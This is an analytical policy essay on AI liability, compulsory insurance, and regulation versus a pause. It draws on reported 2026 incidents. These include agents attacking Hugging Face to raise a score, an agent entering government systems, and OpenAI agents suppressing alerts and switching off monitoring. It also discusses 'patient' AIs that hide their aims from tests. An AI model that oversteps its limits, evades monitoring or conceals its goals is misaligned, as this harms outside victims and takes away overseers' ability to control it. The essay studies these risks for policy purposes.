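In the 2026 incidents, AIs caused harms that nobody asked for, well short of catastrophe, and some of these harms have victims who could sue. This resolves one doubt about the liability proposals. The harms also arise from faults that matter for larger risks, such as agents that ignore limits and developers that fail to notice.

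The incidents are almost no evidence of whether some AIs are waiting for a better chance, because those AIs would have behaved well all year and the list of incidents would look the same. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score, and the one in Australia was trying to get figures for a research task. An AI with such short-term aims has nothing to wait for. The incidents do show that some capable AIs are not patient, which counts against the idea that any AI clever enough to do damage would be clever enough to hold back. But these agents were nowhere near able to take over the world, and the objection is about AIs that could.

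The list may also be incomplete. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Preventing the visible incidents could still reduce the hidden risk. Better isolation and constant monitoring would hamper a patient AI as well as a reckless one, and OpenAI has promised more of both. Training an agent to stay away from government websites would lead to fewer headlines but leave a patient AI as dangerous as before. The near-miss premise is therefore more useful if companies respond to small harms by limiting what every AI can do than if they only correct the behaviour that caused the harm.

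### Refineries and frauds

In oil refining, for comparison, minor accidents gave both good and bad evidence about a major one. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. In the years before it, BP had been reassured by a falling rate of personal injuries. Handrails and hard hats prevent many such injuries but don't prevent explosions, and a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken the falling rate for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

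Investigators also found that the same equipment had been involved in at least eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, flammable vapour gathered near the ground and could have exploded if ignited. These incidents were clear warnings, but a liability rule that required a victim would not have made BP pay for a vapour cloud that dispersed without harming anyone.

A patient AI has more in common with Bernard Madoff than with a refinery, because a refinery has no reason to hide its faults. For decades, Madoff paid his investors whenever they asked for their money. In December 2008 they asked for more than he had, and learned that most of the roughly $65 billion on their statements did not exist. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had been warning regulators since 2000 that the returns were too steady to be real. But until the end, no client who had asked for money had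 a loss to sue over.

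## Whether developers and insurers could pay

Even if a smaller harm comes first and its victims sue, bankruptcy limits what a developer can lose, so Hanson and Weil would both require insurance. Their plans depend on whether anyone will sell it and whether insured developers would be careful.

### The judgment-proof problem

People are judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages they would owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, so he may take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile and take too little care in them.

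Suppose an AI developer is worth $50 billion and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay just $50 million. A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected payment by only $25 million. A developer that cared only about money would not pay for it. Victims would probably recover less than $50 billion, because the company's market value would collapse after the catastrophe and they could not collect its reputation or its staff.

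Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the precaution costs $40 million, and a court would find that taking it was careful enough. Under negligence, a developer that took it would not be liable, so it would spend $40 million to save $50 million. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would not take it. Hanson's choice of strict liability therefore makes insurance more important to his plan.

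Developers have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, full cover in the example would cost $1 billion, and 95% of that would pay for losses the developer would never bear. Insurance also cannot replace liability, because a company that owes its victims nothing has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to a suggestion that insurance alone could make companies bear their costs.

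### Compulsory insurance

Suppose a law requires the developer to insure against the whole $1 trillion, and an insurer sells the policy for $1 billion. The developer will go ahead only if it expects to gain more than $1 billion. If the insurer can check that the developer has taken the $100 million precaution, it can cut the premium to $500 million, which saves the developer five times what the precaution costs. The insurer can also send inspectors, or refuse to cover developers that skip certain precautions.

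All this depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it cannot, the premium stays at $1 billion whatever the developer does, and the insurer pays for any accident. The developer gains nothing by being careful and may take less care than it would uninsured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that in such cases it may be better to require people to own a minimum amount before they start, because they would then have their own money at stake. But this keeps out poorer people whose activity would be worth the risk.

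Insurance could also weaken the deterrent effect of the damages for small harms on which Hanson and Weil rely. If a developer had $10 billion of cover, its insurer would pay even the $2.8 billion bill from the earlier example with all eight of Hanson's conditions, and the developer would lose only through higher premiums later. Some American states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurance against punitive damages for this reason. A large deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, would restore some of the deterrent. A law based on either plan would have to specify which part of the damages the insurance must cover.

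### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers have sometimes made people safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that American car insurers paid for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people have less reason to be careful once they are covered. Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm overall only if people had too little reason to be careful before they were insured.

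He thinks developers of the most advanced AI have too little reason to invest in safety. They may be unable to pay the damages a court would award, they are racing for customers, and rivals can copy their safety research without paying for it. Their founders also tend to be overconfident. He expects insurers to help more with accidents that hurt outsiders than with those that hurt customers, who can take their business elsewhere. His example of an accident that hurts outsiders is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

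He therefore recommends requiring only a few large developers to insure, and only against catastrophes, ideally with a single specialised insurer. The law would forbid them to rely on a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive's money comes from its parent, so it does not help much if the parent cannot pay damages. It also has little independence to refuse cover or demand changes.

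Oil and gas drilling offers some evidence that a requirement can work. Trout cites a 2019 study by Judson Boomhower, who found that environmental outcomes among small drillers in Texas improved after the state made them show they could pay for damage, partly because some small firms left the business. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, though he says that he finished his research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

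### Nuclear power

The closest precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe is American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance, now with $500 million of coverage for each large site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors pay into a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability.

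In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be strict, because the developer is best placed to prevent the harm. It would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and insurers would not have to set aside money for several defendants over one event. It would also be capped, because Trout thinks nobody could afford the premiums otherwise. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap far above its assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would make it pay more than it would now.

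He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers much more careful. In the worked example, a $200 billion cap raises the developer's expected payment to $200 million, so halving the risk saves it $100 million, which is what the precaution costs. The developer would still refuse a precaution costing $150 million, even though society would gain $500 million from it.

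*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American fund. A cap would also exclude the uninsurable risk that Weil wants developers to pay for and that Trout would leave to his proposed government fee on training runs.

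American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sends engineers to inspect reactors. Reactor operators also own a mutual, an insurer that belongs to its customers, and its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects them as well. The Institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the board and the federal regulator. Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which was roughly right, while the government's estimate was once in 20,000 years.

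But the Three Mile Island meltdown happened in 1979, twenty-two years after the Act, and the industry founded the Institute in response. The inspections Trout praises thus came partly from a frightening accident that people survived, and Hanson's critics doubt that AI will provide one. Federal officials also license and inspect every reactor, so it is hard to know how much the insurers added. Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

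### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and stolen data, has a much less encouraging record, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff. In 2012 American officials gathered experts to help the market grow. The officials hoped insurers would learn which safeguards worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security usually pays the same.

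One reason is that security is hard to inspect. Insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that its staff need a second proof of identity to log in, even if it forgot to turn this on for old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers who ask for more intrusive checks risk losing customers to competitors.

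Insurers also lacked good data. Companies hid many attacks, and hackers kept changing their methods. Insurers did not foresee the sharp rise in 2019 and 2020 in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because the victim's customers might use the record in court. This reduced the company's liability but made later attacks harder to prevent.

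Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be worse because its risks change faster and even developers disagree about how to make it safe. They conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to change much.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed on several safeguards to require. He also thinks AI is easier to test than a reactor, because people can attack a working model and see what it does. Even if insurers cannot judge a company's precautions, he says, they can still base its premium on how much it does.

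In the worked example, suppose the premium depends only on how much computing power the developer uses. The $100 million precaution would not lower the premium, so the developer would still refuse it, but training with half as much computing power would halve the premium. This kind of insurance would slow AI development without making each project safer. That would suit people who want a pause, but Hanson wanted developers to take more care while continuing to develop AI.

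### The market in 2026

Insurers have been withdrawing coverage for AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most existing policies date from before the spread of generative AI and are generally thought to cover damage from it, but many companies could lose that coverage when they renew.

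Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but they usually pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says the company is reportedly using some of its own money to pay it, though how much is unclear.

CSIS identifies three main obstacles to insuring AI. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and insurers cannot see which models their customers use or how well they control those models. Because many businesses rely on the same few models, one fault could also produce thousands of claims at once. Fire insurers can spread their risk by covering houses in different cities, but an insurer whose customers all use the same model cannot do this.

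Strict liability might raise the price of insurance further. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* criticises mainstream legal theory for ignoring how much the cost of compensating people through insurance would rise if liability were widened. This cost is a stronger objection to strict liability for every AI harm than to Hanson's rule, which is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes.

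### A mutual, bonds and government money

Trout would like AI developers to form their own mutual insurer. Each would pay premiums according to its risk and lose money if another caused a disaster, so all would have a reason to inspect one another. But five developers worth $50 billion each could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe even if all of them went bankrupt. Members might also agree on lax standards that suited them all. If developers will not form a mutual, Trout suggests that the government could require catastrophe cover and set up a joint company through which insurers would have to provide it.

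Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds in which investors would pay into a separate company, which would keep the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors regular interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the investors' money would go to pay for it. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence. Investors already buy catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, but the whole market was worth only a little over $50 billion in 2025. AI bonds would also need a trigger that a developer could not dispute for years, which is harder to define for a loss of control than for a hurricane, where it can be a wind speed.

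Governments could pay for losses above what private insurers will cover. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare such a backstop for AI, modelled on Price-Anderson. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a European version for nuclear accidents, an international treaty that combines at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million of national cover and €300 million backed by several states. The total is under 0.2% of the $1 trillion in the worked example. If developers get a backstop free, it also recreates the judgment-proof problem, because taxpayers would bear the risk that insurers refused.

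GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic about ordinary insurance. It says insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars for AI risks by 2030, but only if they cooperate on collecting data, setting standards and monitoring customers. It says catastrophes such as loss of control will require special arrangements, possibly including all three of these.

### The price of $10 billion to $100 billion of cover

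McCluskey, who wants the most ambitious developers to carry this much insurance, guessed at prices in his most hopeful scenario. Insurers first ask for more than $10 billion. A year later they sell one policy for $5 billion, and six months after that they sell several for $3 billion each. The first price makes sense only for cover near the top of his range, since nobody would pay $10 billion for $10 billion of cover.

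If the yearly chance of a total loss is 1 in 1,000, expected claims on a $10 billion policy are $10 million a year. But the insurer must have the $10 billion available, and whoever provides it will want to be paid for the risk. If they want 5% a year, the policy costs another $500 million a year. On the same assumptions, a $100 billion policy costs about $5.1 billion a year, which is close to McCluskey's guesses.

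Nobody appears to sell such a policy for AI. OpenAI's reported cover is 3% of McCluskey's minimum, and that minimum is about the size of the largest policies Weil knows of for any purpose. If a law required such a policy now, in practice only companies rich enough to insure themselves could continue. McCluskey would let a company prove that it can insure itself instead of buying a policy.

A policy at Hanson's minimum would also do little to make a rich developer more careful. For the developer worth $50 billion, it would raise the amount at stake in a $1 trillion catastrophe from $50 billion to $60 billion. If the insurer could see the developer's precautions, halving the risk would be worth $30 million to the developer instead of $25 million, still far less than the $100 million it would cost. A start-up worth $1 billion would have eleven times as much at stake with the same policy, but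 the premium would take about half the company's value every year.

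## Regulation in advance or liability afterwards

A $10 billion insurance policy does little to make a rich developer careful about a $1 trillion loss. A government worried about such a loss could instead set rules that developers must follow before any harm occurs. Economists call such rules ex ante regulation, and they call payment after a harm ex post liability. A pause on AI training is an extreme form of ex ante regulation. Hanson proposes ex post liability with one ex ante rule, which requires developers to carry insurance.

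### Shavell's four factors

The standard comparison of regulation and liability is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in a law journal in 1984. He identified four relevant factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Shavell thought societies had mostly chosen sensibly between regulation and liability, leaving ordinary accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Someone who slips on a shop's wet floor knows whom to sue, the shop can pay, and the shopkeeper knows better than any official when to mop. People who live near a chemical plant may not learn for twenty years that its fumes made them ill, and by then the company may no longer exist.

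A rare AI catastrophe looks more like the chemical plant, though not in every respect. Knowledge is the factor that most favours liability. Suppose a precaution would reduce expected harm by $100 million at each of two developers, but would cost one of them $10 million and the other $200 million. A regulator who doesn't know this and requires the precaution from both causes a net loss of $10 million. Under strict liability, only the first developer takes it, for a gain of $90 million. As Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, the court only has to measure the harm that happened, so it doesn't need to know what precautions cost.

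But after a catastrophe, no court will be able to measure the harm and collect payment. Weil therefore asks juries to estimate the risk, and Hanson asks lawmakers to guess at it when they choose M and F, so both proposals lose much of this advantage. Developers still know more than officials about their own models, but they do not always know what those models are doing. OpenAI, for example, learned from Hugging Face that its agents had escaped. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer might notice patterns that no single company could see.

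Injurers' limited ability to pay favours regulation, for the same reasons that led Hanson and Weil to require insurance. Shavell also suggests a tax equal to the expected harm. A firm with $100,000 cannot pay for $1 million of damage, but it can pay a $10,000 tax for a 1% chance of causing that damage. The $50 billion developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm could likewise pay a $1 billion tax. This is close to the fee on training runs that Trout proposes. Weil objects that such taxes suit carbon dioxide, because officials can estimate the damage from each ton, but that nobody can easily estimate how much one developer's decision adds to the risk from AI.

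The chance that those who cause harm will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. Nobody would be left to sue after extinction, and smaller harms may be hard to trace. Shavell notes that victims often know better than the state who hurt them, but that people exposed to an odourless carcinogen may not know that anything is wrong. AI hacking falls somewhere between these cases, since Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who.

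Liability costs less to administer than regulation when harm is rare, because inspectors have to check everyone, while courts examine a company's conduct only after an accident. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) describes this advantage. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so inspecting them would be fairly cheap. Suppose a regulator costs $100 million a year. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the regulator covers its cost by reducing that chance by a tenth. If the chance is 1 in 1 million, the expected harm is only $1 million a year, so the regulator would cost more than the harm it prevented even if it removed the whole risk.

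So this factor depends on the disagreement between Hanson and his opponents about probability, while the factors concerning payment and lawsuits hardly do. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack information, and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay, so each tool can make up for some of the other's failures.

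### Gap-filler or centrepiece

In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in the online magazine Lawfare that tort law has an important but secondary role in governing the most advanced AI. They thought it should mostly fill gaps until governments set up proper regulation. Weil replied in the same magazine that tort law should be the centrepiece.

Hanson starts from the fact that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while other people bear much of the risk. Making developers pay for that risk addresses this directly. Regulators have to write rules for a technology that developers understand better, and some rules will be too strict and others too lax. He adds that developers who expected to pay for accidents would very likely follow the clearly worthwhile rules anyway.

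Weil's best argument is that strict liability gives companies a reason to invent better safety methods. Officials can require companies to use a test that is known to work, and courts can find those that skip it negligent. But nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. If the standard test catches 60% of dangerous faults and a company could invent one that catches 90%, neither the requirement nor the negligence standard gives it a reason to try. Under strict liability, the company would save the damages it would otherwise owe for the extra faults it caught.

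That reward shrinks when the company could not pay for the accident. Weil wants punitive damages to restore it, but these would probably need new legislation. His argument is therefore strong for harms that companies can pay for and much weaker for the catastrophes that worry him most.

Weil's critics feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. He answered that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its expected benefits. If AI benefits people who do not pay for it, he would subsidise the useful work directly, which is better targeted than letting developers impose risks on others without liability.

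They also thought tort law would change too slowly, and that developers who underestimated the danger would carry on despite the threat of liability. Weil agreed that these were important concerns. He wants legislatures to settle the rules early, because companies respond to the damages they expect to pay, and he wants compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money from investors could not deploy its system.

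Weil fairly calls this "a bit of a hybrid", since the insurer would in effect grant a licence. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. They differ mainly over whether an official or an underwriter should make that decision, and who would lose money if it proved wrong.

Weil also rejects the nuclear industry's mix of capped liability and detailed rules as a model for AI. Engineers know how to make reactors safe, so officials can write rules that keep them safe. For AI, he writes, no rules would ensure safety short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. He uses this to argue that developers should bear the cost of a catastrophe, but the same point could support a pause. If nobody can write adequate rules and nobody could pay for the damage, there is a case for not building such systems until one of those things changes.

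### The limits Weil concedes

Weil admits that liability has several gaps. One is that it gives companies too little reason to fund safety research, which is a public good. A company can use a discovery without leaving less of it for others, and the discoverer can hardly keep others from using it. Suppose a new safety method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in expected damages. It is worth $100 million in total, but no single developer would gain by paying for it alone. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) suggests prizes and public subsidies for such research.

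Competition between developers creates another gap. Weil imagines that Meta openly releases a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI rushes out a system that hurts someone. Meta contributed to the accident, but no court could plausibly hold it responsible. He thinks this may justify some direct regulation of openly released models.

A country with strict rules may also lose its AI developers to a country with lax rules. Foreign developers would still be liable for injuries they caused abroad, but the victims might find no assets to seize. Weil would like treaties under which each country's courts enforce the other's judgments, especially between the United States and China, though he doubts this is feasible.

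Liability is even harder to apply to governments, for the reasons Filan gave about Hanson's rule. If the United States nationalised its AI companies, liability would do little to restrain them, though Weil points out that most ordinary regulation would also lose its force. A private company may be unable to keep out another state's hackers, however much it would owe for the consequences, so Weil would add security rules and government help.

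These gaps cover much of what supporters of a pause fear, including races between companies or countries and governments that join the race themselves. Weil may be right that each gap has its own remedy, but adopting all of them would require a good deal of regulation.

### Hanson's rule and a pause at different levels of risk

Hanson rejected the pause proposed in 2023 partly because he thought the danger improbable, but that is a weaker argument against a short pause than it seems. Suppose that six months without new advanced models would cost the world $200 billion in lost benefits, and that extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, the figure used earlier. The pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 400,000. If Hanson's "much less than one percent" means 0.1%, the pause needs to remove just over one four-hundredth of the risk.

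His doubt that a pause would ever end is a stronger objection. If there is a 10% chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent, and a permanent pause would cost $10 quadrillion in lost benefits, the expected loss is $1 quadrillion. To break even, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points, which is more than the total risk Hanson sees. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could still favour the pause if it cut that risk by a sixteenth.

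If the risk is tiny, the main cost of Hanson's rule is insurance. At the earlier estimate of $510 million a year for a $10 billion policy, six developers would pay about $3 billion a year in total. But if nobody will sell the policies, the rule could become a ban with no end date, the kind of pause Hanson most dislikes.

If the risk is large, a pause has the advantage of postponing the danger, while a liability rule lets development continue. But a pause achieves nothing lasting unless people use the time to make AI safer.

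Liability and a pause also require different things from other governments. One country can adopt Hanson's rule alone and give its own companies a reason to take care, although some may move abroad. A country that pauses alone gives up benefits while others continue, so it gains much only if it is far enough ahead that stopping slows the whole field. A worldwide pause would require rival governments to agree and let one another inspect large data centres. Worldwide liability may be even harder to achieve, since Chinese courts would have to make Chinese companies pay American victims, and American courts would have to make American companies pay Chinese victims.

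### California

California has tried several combinations of the two approaches. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against mass casualties and similar disasters, and let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, also sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener, who said the new law focuses on transparency rather than liability, according to Fortune (2025).

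Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A fine of 0.1% of the damage will not deter anyone who is not already worried about the damage. Schwarcz and Wolff still approve of this approach, because the reports would give insurers and regulators the records that cyber insurers lacked for twenty years.

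California did make one change that helps victims. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies from defending themselves in court by blaming an AI's autonomy. It covers companies that developed, modified or used the AI, as the privacy group EPIC explains. LASST cites the law in its suit against OpenAI.

Regulation can also protect developers from liability, as the first version of a third bill, SB 813, would have done. That version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a model injured someone while certified, its developer would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The committee's staff objected that immunity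 removes a reason to be careful and leaves victims to bear losses that other people caused.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) make a respectable argument for such shields in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Because courts make mistakes, even a careful company might lose a ruinous lawsuit, and that risk may lead it to abandon work that would have benefited everyone. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that meeting safety standards should sometimes reduce a company's penalties and sometimes protect it from lawsuits altogether.

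But the argument works only if the standards separate safe companies from dangerous ones. A certificate for an office assistant might do that. If a model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, certifying it would remove the developer's remaining financial reason to keep looking for problems.

Legislators weakened the shield and then dropped it. One version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would only have created a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to undergo an audit. The state will instead set criteria for recognising expert auditors by 2028. If an AI causes harm, an audit of it under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit. A developer can show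 the jury its audit, and the victim can argue that the audit missed the problem.

### The European Union

The European Union has relied more on advance rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's carelessness had led its AI to injure them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

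The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

The EU has kept one form of strict liability in its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products however careful they were. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, and only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

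The directive also usually lets manufacturers escape liability by showing that, given the scientific knowledge of the time, nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence would matter in the cases Hanson cares about, because a developer whose model had concealed its aims from every known test would have a strong claim to it. The directive provides only compensation, so developers would not have to pay extra for the larger danger that an injury revealed.

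### Congress and the states

The United States Congress has passed no comparable law, but members have drafted many bills since the summer of 2026, most of which would regulate in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so it might fall outside the bill on both grounds.

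A few draft bills add liability. In October Representative Lori Trahan released one that would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bipartisan SAFE AI Act combines regulation in advance with liability afterwards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the strongest of three serious bills now before Congress. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the commerce secretary block dangerous releases, and hold developers liable when their models do unintended things to outsiders. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models improve.

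That last power would let officials choose how much to slow AI down without stopping it. It would also require them to decide what rate is safe, the judgement Hanson hoped to avoid. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The liability clause resembles part of Hanson's plan, but Hashim and colleagues do not mention extra damages for near misses or a duty to insure.

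Federal regulation can also displace state law, which includes most American tort law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The balance in Congress has since shifted, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's own draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage.

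States are considering narrower forms of liability. Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* describes a bill, still in committee in November, that would make chatbot companies pay for any injury to a user, even if they had taken all reasonable care. Like the Rhode Island bill, it would give families a remedy and developers a reason to prevent such injuries, but it does not address harms to people who never used the product.

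Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group has asked Congress for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reports and the power to halt dangerous models. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, so the new majority may pass bills that he vetoes.

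### The voluntary accord and the pauses of 2026

Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves. In September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, but Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and that its approach already amounts to approving models before release.

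Several companies also slowed down in 2026, although no law required them to. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

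Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that his company had delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

These decisions count against the view that competition prevents companies from slowing down, and support Hanson's expectation that owners will act when their AIs misbehave. But OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company and broken into government systems, when lawsuits and new laws were becoming more likely. Its conduct shows what a company may do under pressure, but is little evidence of what it would do if its models were dangerous but had not yet embarrassed it.

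The pauses were also short. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the six months that the 2023 open letter asked for. Each company decided for itself when to stop and could restart whenever it chose, and neither could make its rivals wait.

Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he has asked Congress for a speed limit on AIs that help build their successors, and suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model for that work. A legal limit would bind his competitors as well as Anthropic, so the company would lose less by slowing down.

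Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this is too weak. They have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which is close to what Hanson asked his readers to imagine in May 2023.
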